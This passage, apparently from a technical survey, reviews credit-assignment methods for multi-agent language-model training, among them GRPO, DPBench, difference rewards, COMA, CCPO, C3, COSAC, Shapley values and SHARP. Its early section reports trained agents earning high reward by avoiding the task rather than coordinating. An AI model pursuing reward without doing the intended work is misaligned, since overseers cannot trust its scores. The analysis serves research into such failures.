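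The peak at step nine is weak evidence that an earlier checkpoint was better. When each rollout has a 13% chance of avoiding deadlock, an average over six rollouts has a typical random error of about 0.14, which is as large as the untrained model's reward.

The first version of the paper was titled *GRPO Does Not Close the Multi-Agent Coordination Gap*. It blamed the default training recipe and described Mistral-Small as matching the leading models, though it reported that Mistral-Small had eaten nothing at the table of five. The revised version concludes that the reward can be high without progress on the task and that one training run cannot establish a general effect of GRPO.

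The formula and the Mistral-Small result show that the reward can be misleading. A claim about GRPO would need several training runs, because the 30 test episodes measure only how much one trained model's results vary. In the smaller experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its reward from 0.09 to 0.54 in five-round episodes, but the trained model did worse than the original in fifteen-round episodes (0.17 against 0.24). Even a reliable increase in reward would not have shown better coordination, since the model could have earned it by avoiding the forks.

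### Contention among untrained models

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the same problem without any joint training, and measures deadlocks and meals separately. It compares five language models and a random player, with the philosophers acting either all at once or in turn. The prompt tells the models to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. The table shows results for five philosophers who cannot send messages, with 20 or 30 episodes per cell.

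| Model | Deadlocks, all at once | Meals per step, all at once | Deadlocks, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random player | 13% | 0.303 | 0% |

Deadlock counts and meals per step rank the players differently. The random player had the fewest deadlocks when everyone acted at once, but three of the language models ate more meals per step. Claude had more than twice as many deadlocks as GPT-5.2 but slightly more meals per step. One reason is that an episode ends at a deadlock, so a team that eats quickly and then gets stuck can still average many meals per step.

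A team's score also depends on how deadlock is defined. When acting in turn, Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting. The benchmark counted a long period without progress as a deadlock, but a team that never touched a fork would count as a success under the reward in the GRPO study.

A transcript from the first version of DPBench shows how agreement can cause a deadlock. Three GPT-5.2 philosophers each reasoned that a consistent order would help, and all picked up the fork on their right. The rule was sensible, but it works only if neighbours reach for different sides.

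A single round of messages raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65% and Llama's from 77% to 93%, and slightly lowered Gemini's, from 90% to 86.7%. With three rounds of discussion before each action, Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 episodes, and its meal rate rose to 0.557. With five rounds, it had one deadlock.

Changing the prompt had a similar effect on Gemini:

| Prompt | Deadlocks | Meals per step | Fairness |
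|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only, no stated goal | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Default | 90% | 0.146 | 0.83 |
| Think about what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 | 0.62 |
| Sometimes wait before acting | 0% | 0.275 | 0.51 |
| Even-numbered start right, odd-numbered start left | 0% | 0.733 | 0.41 |

With only the rules, the team got a perfect fairness score because no one ate. The even–odd rule prevents deadlock, which can occur only if every philosopher holds the fork on the same side while waiting for the other. That rule produced the most meals but shared them least evenly.

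Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the failures come from the protocol around the models, not from an inability to coordinate. Their results support the claim about the protocol for Gemini, the only model they tested with these prompts and with several rounds of discussion. But following an even–odd rule shows that a model can use a convention someone else designed, not that it can develop one with its teammates.

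The discussion rounds are better evidence that agents responded to one another, but they also prompted each agent more often to think about its neighbours before acting. Even without messages, instructing agents to do this cut deadlocks to 5%. Repeating the three rounds with the messages blanked out would show how much of the improvement came from what the agents told each other.

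## Asking what would have happened had one agent acted differently

Removing an agent's messages or giving it a new partner shows how much the agent matters on average, but training needs a number for each output in each rollout. One such number is the *counterfactual advantage*, which is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had acted differently. Methods for computing it differ in what they substitute for the agent's output, whether the other agents can respond to the change, and whether the new outcome is observed or predicted.

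### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied how to reward each program in a large group so that the group does well on a common goal. They considered *difference rewards*, which have the form

$$D_i=R(y_i,y_{-i})-b_i(y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ stands for the outputs of all agents except $i$. The reference value $b_i$ may depend on those outputs but not on agent $i$'s own. If the teammates' outputs stay fixed, any change in $y_i$ changes $D_i$ and the team reward by the same amount, so an agent can't gain at the team's expense. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) calls a reward with this property *factored*. The careless split of the team reward in the opening section was not factored, because an agent could raise its own share from 5 to 6 while lowering the team's reward from 10 to 7.

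The plain team reward is also factored, with $b_i=0$, but it varies with everyone's luck. A good choice of $b_i$ cancels some of that variation. There are three common choices:

- Remove the agent and score what the others produce without it.
- Replace the agent's output with a fixed default $c_i$, so that $b_i=R(c_i,y_{-i})$.
- Average over the outputs the agent could have written, weighted by how likely it was to write them:

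$$b_i=\sum_{y_i'}\pi_i(y_i'\mid x_i)\,R(y_i',y_{-i})$$

Wolpert and Tumer call the version with the average the *aristocrat utility*. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the name loosely reflects how it compares an agent's actual action with its average one. The versions that remove the agent or use a default are forms of the *wonderful life utility*. They are easier to compute than the aristocrat utility but noisier, though usually less noisy than the team reward.

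The date-sorting program shows how much the choice matters. Suppose model A writes a right half 75% of the time and model B 50%, independently, and the default for A's half is a stock date reader that works. A's difference reward is then:

| A's half | B's half | Remove A's half | Use the stock date reader | Average over A's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| wrong | right | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
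| right or wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B's half is correct, a correct half from A scores 1 more than a wrong one in every column, so all three choices give A the same average update. But if A's half is removed, the program never works, so the subtracted term is always 0 and A gets the plain team reward. With the stock reader, A never gets a positive score, because it can at best match the default. As Zhang points out, changing the default changes the quantity that the method estimates. Only the average shows whether A did better or worse than it usually does.

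### The four rollouts again

In the earlier group of four rollouts, A was right three times and B twice, which matches these rates. The table compares MAGRPO's shared advantages with the counterfactual ones.

| Rollout | A's half | B's half | Shared advantage | A's counterfactual advantage | B's counterfactual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | +0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 2 and 4 | right | wrong | −0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
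| 3 | wrong | right | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

In rollouts 2 and 4, A no longer gets a penalty for B's mistake. A's advantage is 0 because the program would have failed whatever A wrote. B's is −0.5 because the program would have succeeded half the time if B had tried again. When both halves are right, B gets more credit than A because A is usually right anyway.

Over many rollouts, A's right halves average +0.125 and its wrong ones −0.375. A shared advantage with an accurate baseline gives the same averages so, as in the game with interfaces X and Y, the only possible benefit of the counterfactual version is less noise, and it doesn't always provide that. If a single weight controls each model's chance of being right, the counterfactual baseline halves the variance of B's update compared with subtracting the team's true average reward, but it raises the variance of A's by 38%. This happens because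 A's rare mistakes have large gradients and now receive −0.75 or 0 instead of always receiving −0.375. With many teammates, removing the noise added by their luck usually matters far more than this side effect.

To compute the average, a program needs rewards for outputs that the agent never wrote. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, predicts them with a critic that receives every agent's action. Its advantage is

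$$A_i=Q(h,y_i,y_{-i})-\sum_{y_i'}\pi_i(y_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(h,y_i',y_{-i})$$

where $h$ is the whole situation, $h_i$ is the part that agent $i$ observes, and $Q$ is the critic's prediction of the total reward to come. The critic values all of one agent's actions in a single pass, as Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) explain in *COSAC*, but it has to represent every combination of actions, about a million for ten agents with four actions each. A language model has far too many possible outputs to list, so methods for language models sample a few instead.

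### Letting later agents respond

The aristocrat utility and COMA keep the teammates' actions fixed. This is correct when all agents act at once, but in a sequential team an early output also changes what later agents write.

Suppose model A chooses between interfaces X and Y, and model B reads A's half and always matches it. As before, the program scores 1 with X and 0.6 with Y, and it crashes if the halves don't match. If A had chosen X instead of Y, B would have followed, and the reward would have risen by 0.4. A calculation that keeps B's output fixed predicts a crash instead. If A picks X with probability $p$, the two calculations give these advantages:

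| A's choice | B's output stays fixed | B responds to A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1-p$ | $0.4(1-p)$ |
| Y | $0.6p$ | $-0.4p$ |

When B's output stays fixed, both choices look good because switching to the other would cause a crash. X gets the larger advantage only while $p$ is below 62.5%. Above that, training pushes A back towards Y, so A settles at picking X 62.5% of the time and the team averages 0.85 instead of 1. This credit is biased because the baseline depends on B's output, which now depends on A's choice.

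The remedy is to fix only what came before. For agents that act in the order $1,2,\dots,n$, Deshmukh and colleagues define the *sequential aristocrat utility*, whose advantage is

$$A_i=\mathbb{E}[R\mid y_1,\dots,y_i]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}]$$

This is the change in the expected reward once agent $i$'s output is known, with later agents free to respond to that output. It includes the agent's direct contribution and its effect on later agents. Three recent methods for language models estimate this quantity, or something close to it, without COMA's critic.

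### CCPO: running the solver without the thinker

In counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO), Li and colleagues remove the first agent from a two-agent team. A *thinker* writes some reasoning, and a *solver* reads it and gives the answer. Training on one problem works as follows:

1. The thinker writes four messages, and the solver answers once after reading each.
2. The solver also answers the problem four times without any message.
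3. For each rollout, the program subtracts the reward of one solver-only answer from the reward of the joint answer.
4. The program rescales these differences with running statistics, compresses them to between −1 and 1, and normalises them within the group. The results are the thinker's advantages.

Without the solver there is no answer to score, so the solver needs a different signal. This signal is $g\,z_{\text{joint}}+(1-g)\,z_{\text{solo}}$, where the two $z$ terms are the standardised rewards with and without the thinker. The weight $g$ moves towards 1 if the thinker has helped in the past and towards 0 if it has not.

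For each problem, CCPO generates 12 outputs instead of 8 and scores 8 answers instead of 4. The solver samples its solo answer separately, so the solver-only reward does not depend on the thinker's message and is a valid baseline. Li and colleagues show that subtracting this reward lowers the variance if it is a better baseline than zero.

But GRPO already subtracts the group mean from each reward. The expected solver-only reward is the same for all four rollouts, so this cancels it, and the solver-only rewards contribute only random variation. Suppose all four joint answers are right and the solver alone is right twice. Subtracting the solver-only rewards from the joint rewards gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which become advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, even though all four messages led to a right answer. Averaging the four solver-only rewards before subtracting them would remove this noise, but with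 right-or-wrong rewards it would also give exactly the advantages that GRPO computes from the shared reward. CCPO can therefore detect whether the thinker helps in general, but it is no better than the shared reward at showing which of the thinker's messages helped on a given problem.

The results are mixed. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with the shared reward and then with CCPO, both using GRPO.

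| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO scored higher in 13 of the 16 comparisons, but each number comes from a single run, and the gains on MATH500 are between 5 and 11 problems out of 500. CCPO scored lower on AIME 2025 with both models that have results. When used with GSPO, a related optimiser, CCPO raised one model's MATH500 score from 57.8% to 59.2% and lowered another's from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues did not test the thinker's and solver's signals separately, so any real gain could come from the solver's signal. The paper also tests SEPO, in which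 the agents rate themselves and each other.

Removing an agent also mixes the quality of its message with the effect of having any message at all. *The Trace Is the State* reports a test on 150 mathematics problems in which the researchers blanked the first agent's plan in a three-agent team. In the 52 problems where the plan strongly influenced the answer and the sampled plans differed in value, having a plan raised the reward by an average of only 0.02, but the middle half of the differences ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. For a given problem, this shift is the same for every plan the agent might write, so it doesn't change how the plans rank, but it makes comparing one agent's credit with another's misleading.

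### C3: replaying the later agents

*The Trace Is the State* proposes C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. Instead of removing a message, C3 replaces it with another that the same agent could have written, then runs the rest of the team again:

1. The team attempts a task with its current weights, and the program records everything the agents read and write.
2. At a chosen point in the record, the acting agent writes several alternative messages from the same context.
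3. The program inserts each alternative, and the later agents continue to the end, once or several times.
4. Each alternative's value is the average final reward of its continuations. Its advantage is that value minus the average for the other alternatives.

In the main experiment, a reasoner writes two plans for each problem and an actor writes four solutions to each plan. Suppose the solutions to the first plan score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and those to the second score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The plans average 0.75 and 0.25, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The program compares each solution only with the others for the same plan, so a correct solution gets +0.33 if it follows the good plan and +1 if it follows the bad one. With a shared advantage and no scaling, every correct solution would get +0.5.

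Unlike AT-GRPO, C3 continues every alternative to the end, so it could reward a unit test that later helps a coder find a bug.

Running the later agents again need not take much computation, because the program reuses everything before the chosen point. The two plans and eight solutions make 10 messages, whereas eight separate attempts by a two-agent team need 16. Reusing plans reduces their variety, though, since the reasoner writes two per problem instead of eight.

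C3's estimates are right on average only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. This is easy when agents only exchange text. When agents use tools, restoring the conversation is not enough because, for example, it does not bring back a file that an agent has deleted. The record must also cover what the tools returned, what the agents stored in memory, and how the system decided who acts next.

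Even a complete text record does not restore a model's exact internal state. Feeding the same text back in produces slightly different rounding errors, because the order of the arithmetic depends on how the software groups its work. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how this affects estimates of a single token's contribution to an answer. In the main test, feeding the text back in changed an estimate's sign (positive, negative or zero) in 34% of the usable cases, compared with 15% when the measurement was repeated from the saved internal state. Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order removed both kinds of disagreement. The errors averaged about zero, so they should add some noise to C3 but little bias.

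The main source of noise is the later agents' own randomness. If $n$ alternatives get $c$ continuations each, and the final reward has variance $\sigma^2$ for a given alternative, the noise in one advantage has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

The number of agents does not appear in this formula, and measurements on teams with 2 to 10 decision points stayed within 10% of the values it gives. Credit can still be less reliable in large teams, because the signal can shrink. The researchers tested reliability by splitting each message's continuations in half and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

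| Team | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance with four continuations | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

All of these figures are for the first agent in the chain. In the ten-agent team, this agent only restates the problem, so its choice of words hardly affects the result. Each alternative there would need about 65 continuations before the noise fell to the level of the signal. Two agents that took two turns each reached an agreement of 0.46, much higher than the three-agent chain, so the number of decisions alone does not determine reliability.

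Two-agent teams of 4-billion-parameter models trained with C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a critic. All three methods used eight final rewards per problem. Five training runs per method provide much stronger evidence than one, but each message was limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, so much of C3's 8-point lead over MAGRPO may reflect learning to finish within a tight limit.

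C3's lead was smaller with the longer limit. C3 reached 89.5% on MATH500, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed and its score fell to 1.9%. Averaged over four benchmarks, C3 scored 65.3%, the MAGRPO checkpoint from before the collapse 64.0%, and the untrained team 63.0%. These figures come from one training run per method. C3 used 120 million training tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO.

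### COSAC: predicting the reward of continuations

C3 needs a final reward for every continuation, which is a problem if scoring is slow or expensive. COSAC, the method that Deshmukh and colleagues propose, generates continuations but predicts their rewards:

1. The team completes a batch of rollouts, and the scorer scores each of them once.
2. The program fits a model that predicts the team reward from the agents' outputs.
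3. For each agent in each rollout, the program keeps the outputs up to and including the agent's own, samples several continuations from the later agents, and averages their predicted rewards. It then subtracts the average predicted reward when the agent's own output is resampled too.
4. The program updates the agents one at a time, from first to last.

In its simplest form, the reward model is a sum with one term per agent,

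$$\hat R(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat\varphi_k(y_k)$$

and the program fits it by ridge regression, a version of least squares that discourages large coefficients. The advantage then splits into a direct effect, which is the agent's own term minus its usual value, and an indirect effect, which is the change in the later agents' terms. In a test without the indirect effect, COSAC did as well or slightly better when later agents had no systematic tendency to follow earlier ones. It did clearly worse when they followed them closely.

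The regression can only learn about outputs that recur, and long texts almost never do. So for free text, the program uses a small language model to convert each output into a vector, then sorts the vectors into four to eight bins per agent. All outputs in a bin get the same coefficients. Correct code and a near copy with one wrong symbol could easily share a bin, and the reward model would then treat them as the same output.

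A sum can work even if the true reward is not a sum. In the date-sorting program, with the rates of 75% and 50%, a sum fitted to enough data would give A +0.125 for a right half and −0.375 for a wrong one, whatever B did. These are exactly A's average advantages. It works because the two models write in parallel, so neither needs to adapt to the other's output.

#### Small games

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on a game in which each agent observes the earlier choices and picks one of four actions. The team reward is a sum of individual terms and, in some versions, terms for pairs of agents. The table gives normalised regret, a measure of the reward lost during learning (lower is better), averaged over 15 versions of the game with 300 runs each.

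| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

MAGRPO did best with two agents, where each agent has only one teammate whose luck needs to be removed. COSAC led by 0.001 with four agents, which is within the standard error, and by 18% with ten. HA-GRPO, which corrects for updating agents one at a time, did worse than MAGRPO at every team size.

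COSAC improved credit assignment much more than it improved learning. With 16 agents and a reward that was a plain sum, the mean squared error of its advantages was one-thirtieth of MAGRPO's and about half of C3's.

C3's high regret is mostly due to what the comparison counted. Every method got the same number of interactions with the game, and C3 used many of them on replays, which left fewer updates. COSAC's sampled continuations did not count towards the limit. This is reasonable if scoring involves a robot or a large judge model. For mathematics problems, checking an answer takes almost no computation and generating text takes most of it, which is why C3 needed less computation than MAGRPO in the C3 paper's experiments.

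The *XOR game* tests what happens when the team's reward is not a sum of individual contributions. The first agent picks one of four numbered actions, and the second sees that choice and then picks one too. The team gets 1 if both numbers are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. If the second agent picks an even number, the team gets 1 when the first number was even and −1 when it was odd, so no single value for picking an even number is right in both cases.

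With one term per agent, COSAC had a regret of 0.144, worse than MAGRPO's 0.104. Deshmukh and colleagues then added a term for every pair of actions, which lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084 and cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.742 to 0.643. In a version where the contributions did add up, the extra terms were unnecessary and raised COSAC's regret from 0.160 to 0.183, still below MAGRPO's 0.215.

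#### Science questions and code

In the first test with language models, four 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents took turns answering multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, each reading the earlier agents' reasoning. The chosen letter served as the bin, so this task suits COSAC well. In one rollout, the question was which material would spread out to fill a larger container. The first and last agents correctly chose air, and the other two chose water. MAGRPO gave all four an advantage of −0.016. COSAC gave the two right answers +0.040 and +0.138 and each wrong one −0.109.

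The team reward was the share of agents that answered correctly, a score for agreeing on the right answer, or an equal mix of the two. The table gives the average reward during training and the reward at the end.

| Reward | MAGRPO, during training | COSAC, during training | MAGRPO, at the end | COSAC, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the right answer | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
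| Equal mix | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Share of right agents | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC learned faster with all three rewards. With the agreement reward, it reduced the shortfall from a perfect score during training by 17%. C3 averaged between 0.564 and 0.629 during training, but it got two base rollouts per update instead of eight, to keep the number of scoring calls roughly equal. Each run trained on one of only ten questions, so the test measures how fast a team learns one answer, not whether it gets better at science. The sampled continuations also take time. The researchers reserved three hours of computing per run for COSAC and one and a half for MAGRPO.

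The coding test used four 1.7-billion-parameter agents: a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser. They trained on ten short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, one at a time, with three runs per task. The reward was the share of unit tests that the final program passed. Over training, COSAC's average reward was 0.948 and MAGRPO's was 0.867, so COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score was 61% smaller.

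One task, converting degrees to radians, accounts for 81% of the mean gain. COSAC averaged 0.964 on it and MAGRPO 0.305. Without that task, the reduction in the shortfall is 24%. Over all ten tasks, COSAC did better on four, tied on two and did worse on four. In 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, both methods ended with the same reward, so the gain was mainly in speed. The overall difference has a p-value of 0.051, which is only a rough guide because runs on the same task are not independent.

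The reward model in this test also had little data. With eight bins for each of the four agents, it had 32 individual terms and 384 pair terms, but each run produced only 360 scored rollouts. COSAC also used four times MAGRPO's learning rate, to make up for advantages that were about a quarter as large. Deshmukh and colleagues did not run MAGRPO at the higher rate, so the test cannot show how much of the faster learning came from better credit assignment rather than larger steps.

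## Dividing the reward by average contribution

A counterfactual advantage measures one agent's effect on the team's reward, and the agents' effects need not add up to that reward. In the date-sorting program, removing either half reduces the reward from 1 to 0, so each model seems to contribute 1, for a total of 2. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings into shares that add up to the total. An agent's *Shapley value* is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble.

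### Averaging over every order

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ agents, and let $v(S)$ be the reward that a subset $S$ of them, called a *coalition*, would earn without the others. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S}w_s\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad w_s=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out agent $i$, and $s$ is the number of agents in $S$. The term in brackets is what agent $i$ adds to $S$. The weight $w_s$ is the share of the $n!$ possible orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$.

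Four properties single out this rule, and no other rule has all of them:

- The shares add up to the whole team's reward, provided that a team with no members earns 0.
- Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- An agent that never changes any coalition's reward gets 0.
- If the reward is the sum of two scores, an agent's share is the sum of its shares of each.

An equal split lacks the third property, because an agent whose function nobody calls would still get a share.

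With two agents there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,v(\{A\})+\tfrac12\,\big[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\big]$$

In the date-sorting program neither half works alone, so each model gets 0.5.

If a third model, C, writes a second working date reader, the program needs B and either A or C. B adds 1 unless it joins first, so its average contribution is 2/3. A adds 1 only in the order B, A, C, and C only in the order B, C, A, so each gets 1/6. Scoring each model by what the full team loses without it would instead give 1 to B and 0 to both A and C, since A and C can replace each other.

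The same rule can divide a reward among things other than agents. For example, *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies it to several candidate answers from one model.

### The cost of trying every coalition

Each agent can be in or out of a coalition, so $n$ agents have $2^n$ possible coalitions, which is 4 for two agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. To value each coalition, we have to run that team of language models and score the result. With ten agents and groups of eight rollouts, computing exact shares for every rollout would take about 8,000 runs per prompt.

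Sampling reduces the number of runs needed for large teams. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward &amp; Who Gets the Blame?*, suggest drawing $M$ random orders and averaging what each agent adds as it joins. The estimate is right on average and takes about $Mn$ runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its standard error is at most $1/\sqrt M$, or 0.1 with 100 orders. Using 100 orders takes 2,000 runs instead of a million for twenty agents, but for ten agents it takes 1,000, almost as many as the exact calculation.

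The substitute that needs the fewest runs is the *leave-one-out* contribution, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which takes only $n+1$ runs for the whole team. It is one term of the Shapley sum, with a weight of $1/n$. *Compositional RL* compares it with the Shapley value on four specialised 7-billion-parameter models, few enough to run all 16 coalitions. Over 64 combinations of model, dataset and collaboration method, the correlation was 0.66 between the values and 0.42 between the rankings, so leave-one-out is a rough guide to which model contributed most. It was almost always lower than the Shapley value, as with the two date readers, because the remaining models could partly make up for the missing one.

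### What it means to remove a model

A coalition's value also depends on what takes the missing agent's place. Suppose a writer drafts an answer, a checker comments on it, and the writer submits a final version. The full team is right 80% of the time.

| What replaces the checker | Success without the checker | Checker's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A blank comment, which confuses the writer | 50% | 30 points |
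| Nothing: the step is skipped and the draft goes out | 60% | 20 points |
| A smaller model that also checks drafts | 70% | 10 points |

The checker's work is the same in every row. Replacing its comment with a blank one tests the writer in an unfamiliar situation, skipping its step measures the value of having a checker at all, and substituting a smaller model measures only what this checker adds to basic skill. Yang and colleagues warn that a weak default makes specialists look more valuable than they are, while a strong one can hide real contributions.

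The default also changes what the shares add up to. If a default model fills every empty role, a team with no trained members can still earn a reward, and the Shapley values add up to the trained team's average reward minus the default team's. If the trained team averages 0.8 and the default team 0.5, the values add up to 0.3. Yang and colleagues' guarantee that the shares add up to the team's reward therefore holds only if the default team scores 0.

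### A fair share can reward the wrong action

Even exact Shapley values can be a poor training signal. Suppose an agent can choose between a cooperative action, which earns reward only with its partner, and a self-sufficient action, which earns the team less but also earns reward when the agent is alone. The partner earns 0 alone.

| Agent's action | Team's reward | Agent alone | Agent's Shapley value | Partner's Shapley value | Agent's leave-one-out contribution |
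|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-sufficient | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Becoming self-sufficient raises the agent's own share by 0.2 and lowers the team's reward by 0.2. The shares in each row divide the team's reward fairly, but training on them would teach the agent the action that is worse for the team.

The two-agent formula shows why. Written out, it is

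$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,v(\{A,B\})+\tfrac12\,v(\{A\})-\tfrac12\,v(\{B\})$$

The last term doesn't depend on what A does, so training A on its Shapley value amounts to training it half on the team's reward and half on what it could earn alone. This training will favour self-sufficiency whenever A's solo reward rises by more than the team's reward falls.

A Shapley reward would be the right objective if the partner were missing half the time. Otherwise it rewards redundancy that the team doesn't need. In the MAGRPO coding experiments, the main agent often wrote a complete solution as a backup for the helper. A Shapley reward would encourage this, since the backup lets the main agent succeed without the helper.

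Leave-one-out contributions favour the cooperative action because they subtract a number the agent can't affect, as difference rewards do. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) describes the same trade-off for agents that choose which resources to share, such as links in a network. Shapley shares add up to the total and always allow a stable outcome, but it may be inefficient. Marginal contributions may not add up to the total, but they always make the best joint choice an equilibrium. Worse equilibria can also exist, as in the game with interfaces X and Y.

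Whether the shares add up to the total reward matters little in GRPO training. Unlike a company dividing a bonus, a training program has no fixed sum to distribute, and GRPO subtracts the mean from the rewards anyway.

Even the leave-one-out calculation can be unnecessary in a group-relative method. *Compositional RL* trains one model among frozen teammates and uses the plain team reward, because the average reward without that model cancels, as the expected solver-only reward does in CCPO. With a 27-billion-parameter model and three larger teammates, it gave the best team result against five alternatives in 21 of 24 combinations of task and collaboration method. Average gains over the untrained model ranged from 4.0 to 5.4 points.

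Two of the alternatives trained the model on its solo reward, which usually, but not always, helped the team too. On a multilingual test, training with DAPO raised the model's solo score by 6.2 points but lowered one team's score by 3.6. So solo and team performance can conflict in practice, though none of the experiments used the Shapley value itself as a reward.

### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for a planner that delegates web searches to workers. One model plays all the roles. In rollout $j$, agent $i$ gets the reward

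$$R_{j,i}=0.9\,R_j+0.9\,C_{j,i}+0.1\,T_{j,i}$$

$R_j$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and every agent receives it. $T_{j,i}$ is the average validity score of the agent's tool calls. $C_{j,i}$ is the agent's marginal credit. For a worker, the program masks its contribution, gets a new final answer and computes

$$C_{j,i}=R_j-R_j^{\setminus i}$$

where $R_j^{\setminus i}$ is the reward without that worker.

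Despite the name "Shapley-based", each worker's credit is a single leave-one-out difference. It ignores smaller coalitions, so two workers that found the same fact would both get a credit of 0. The planner's credit is a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as 0. It therefore measures whether the workers were needed, not what the team would lose without the planner. A planner that could have answered without help gets less credit than one that could not, which may encourage unnecessary delegation.

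SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards using that agent's own mean and standard deviation over eight rollouts, much as Dr. MAS does. The table shows a worker's advantages in a group of four rollouts, one of each kind, and omits the tool reward.

| Answer with the worker | Answer without the worker | Credit | Reward | SHARP advantage | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | +1 | 1.8 | +1.34 | +1 |
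| right | right | 0 | 0.9 | +0.45 | +1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −1 |
| wrong | right | −1 | −0.9 | −1.34 | −1 |

The worker gets the strongest update when it changed the result. If the answer without the worker doesn't depend on what the worker wrote, that answer's reward, $R_j^{\setminus i}$, acts as a baseline. Before normalisation, the credit then changes the noise in the worker's updates and the size of their average, but not the average's direction.

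That condition can fail when several workers act in turn, because SHARP's definition keeps the other agents' interactions unchanged when it masks one worker's. Suppose one worker finds the name of a town, and the planner then asks another for that town's population. Masking the first reply leaves the town's name in the second request, so the final answer is still right. The first worker's credit is biased, not just noisy, because it gets 0 although the rest of the search depended on its reply.

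Mistakes in the scoring also carry over into the credit. In one published example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answered accordingly. With the report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the benchmark's expected answer, so the worker's credit was −1.

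#### Results and ablations

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 6,000 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. They did not train it on the other three benchmarks, which test web research and retrieval. MATPO is a planner–worker method that gives every agent the same team reward. Scores are in percent.

| System | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
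|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner and workers | 38.2 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| One agent with GRPO | 45.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| MATPO | 47.0 | 31.7 | 7.5 | 37.1 | 30.8 |
| SHARP | 50.8 | 33.7 | 8.5 | 37.3 | 32.6 |

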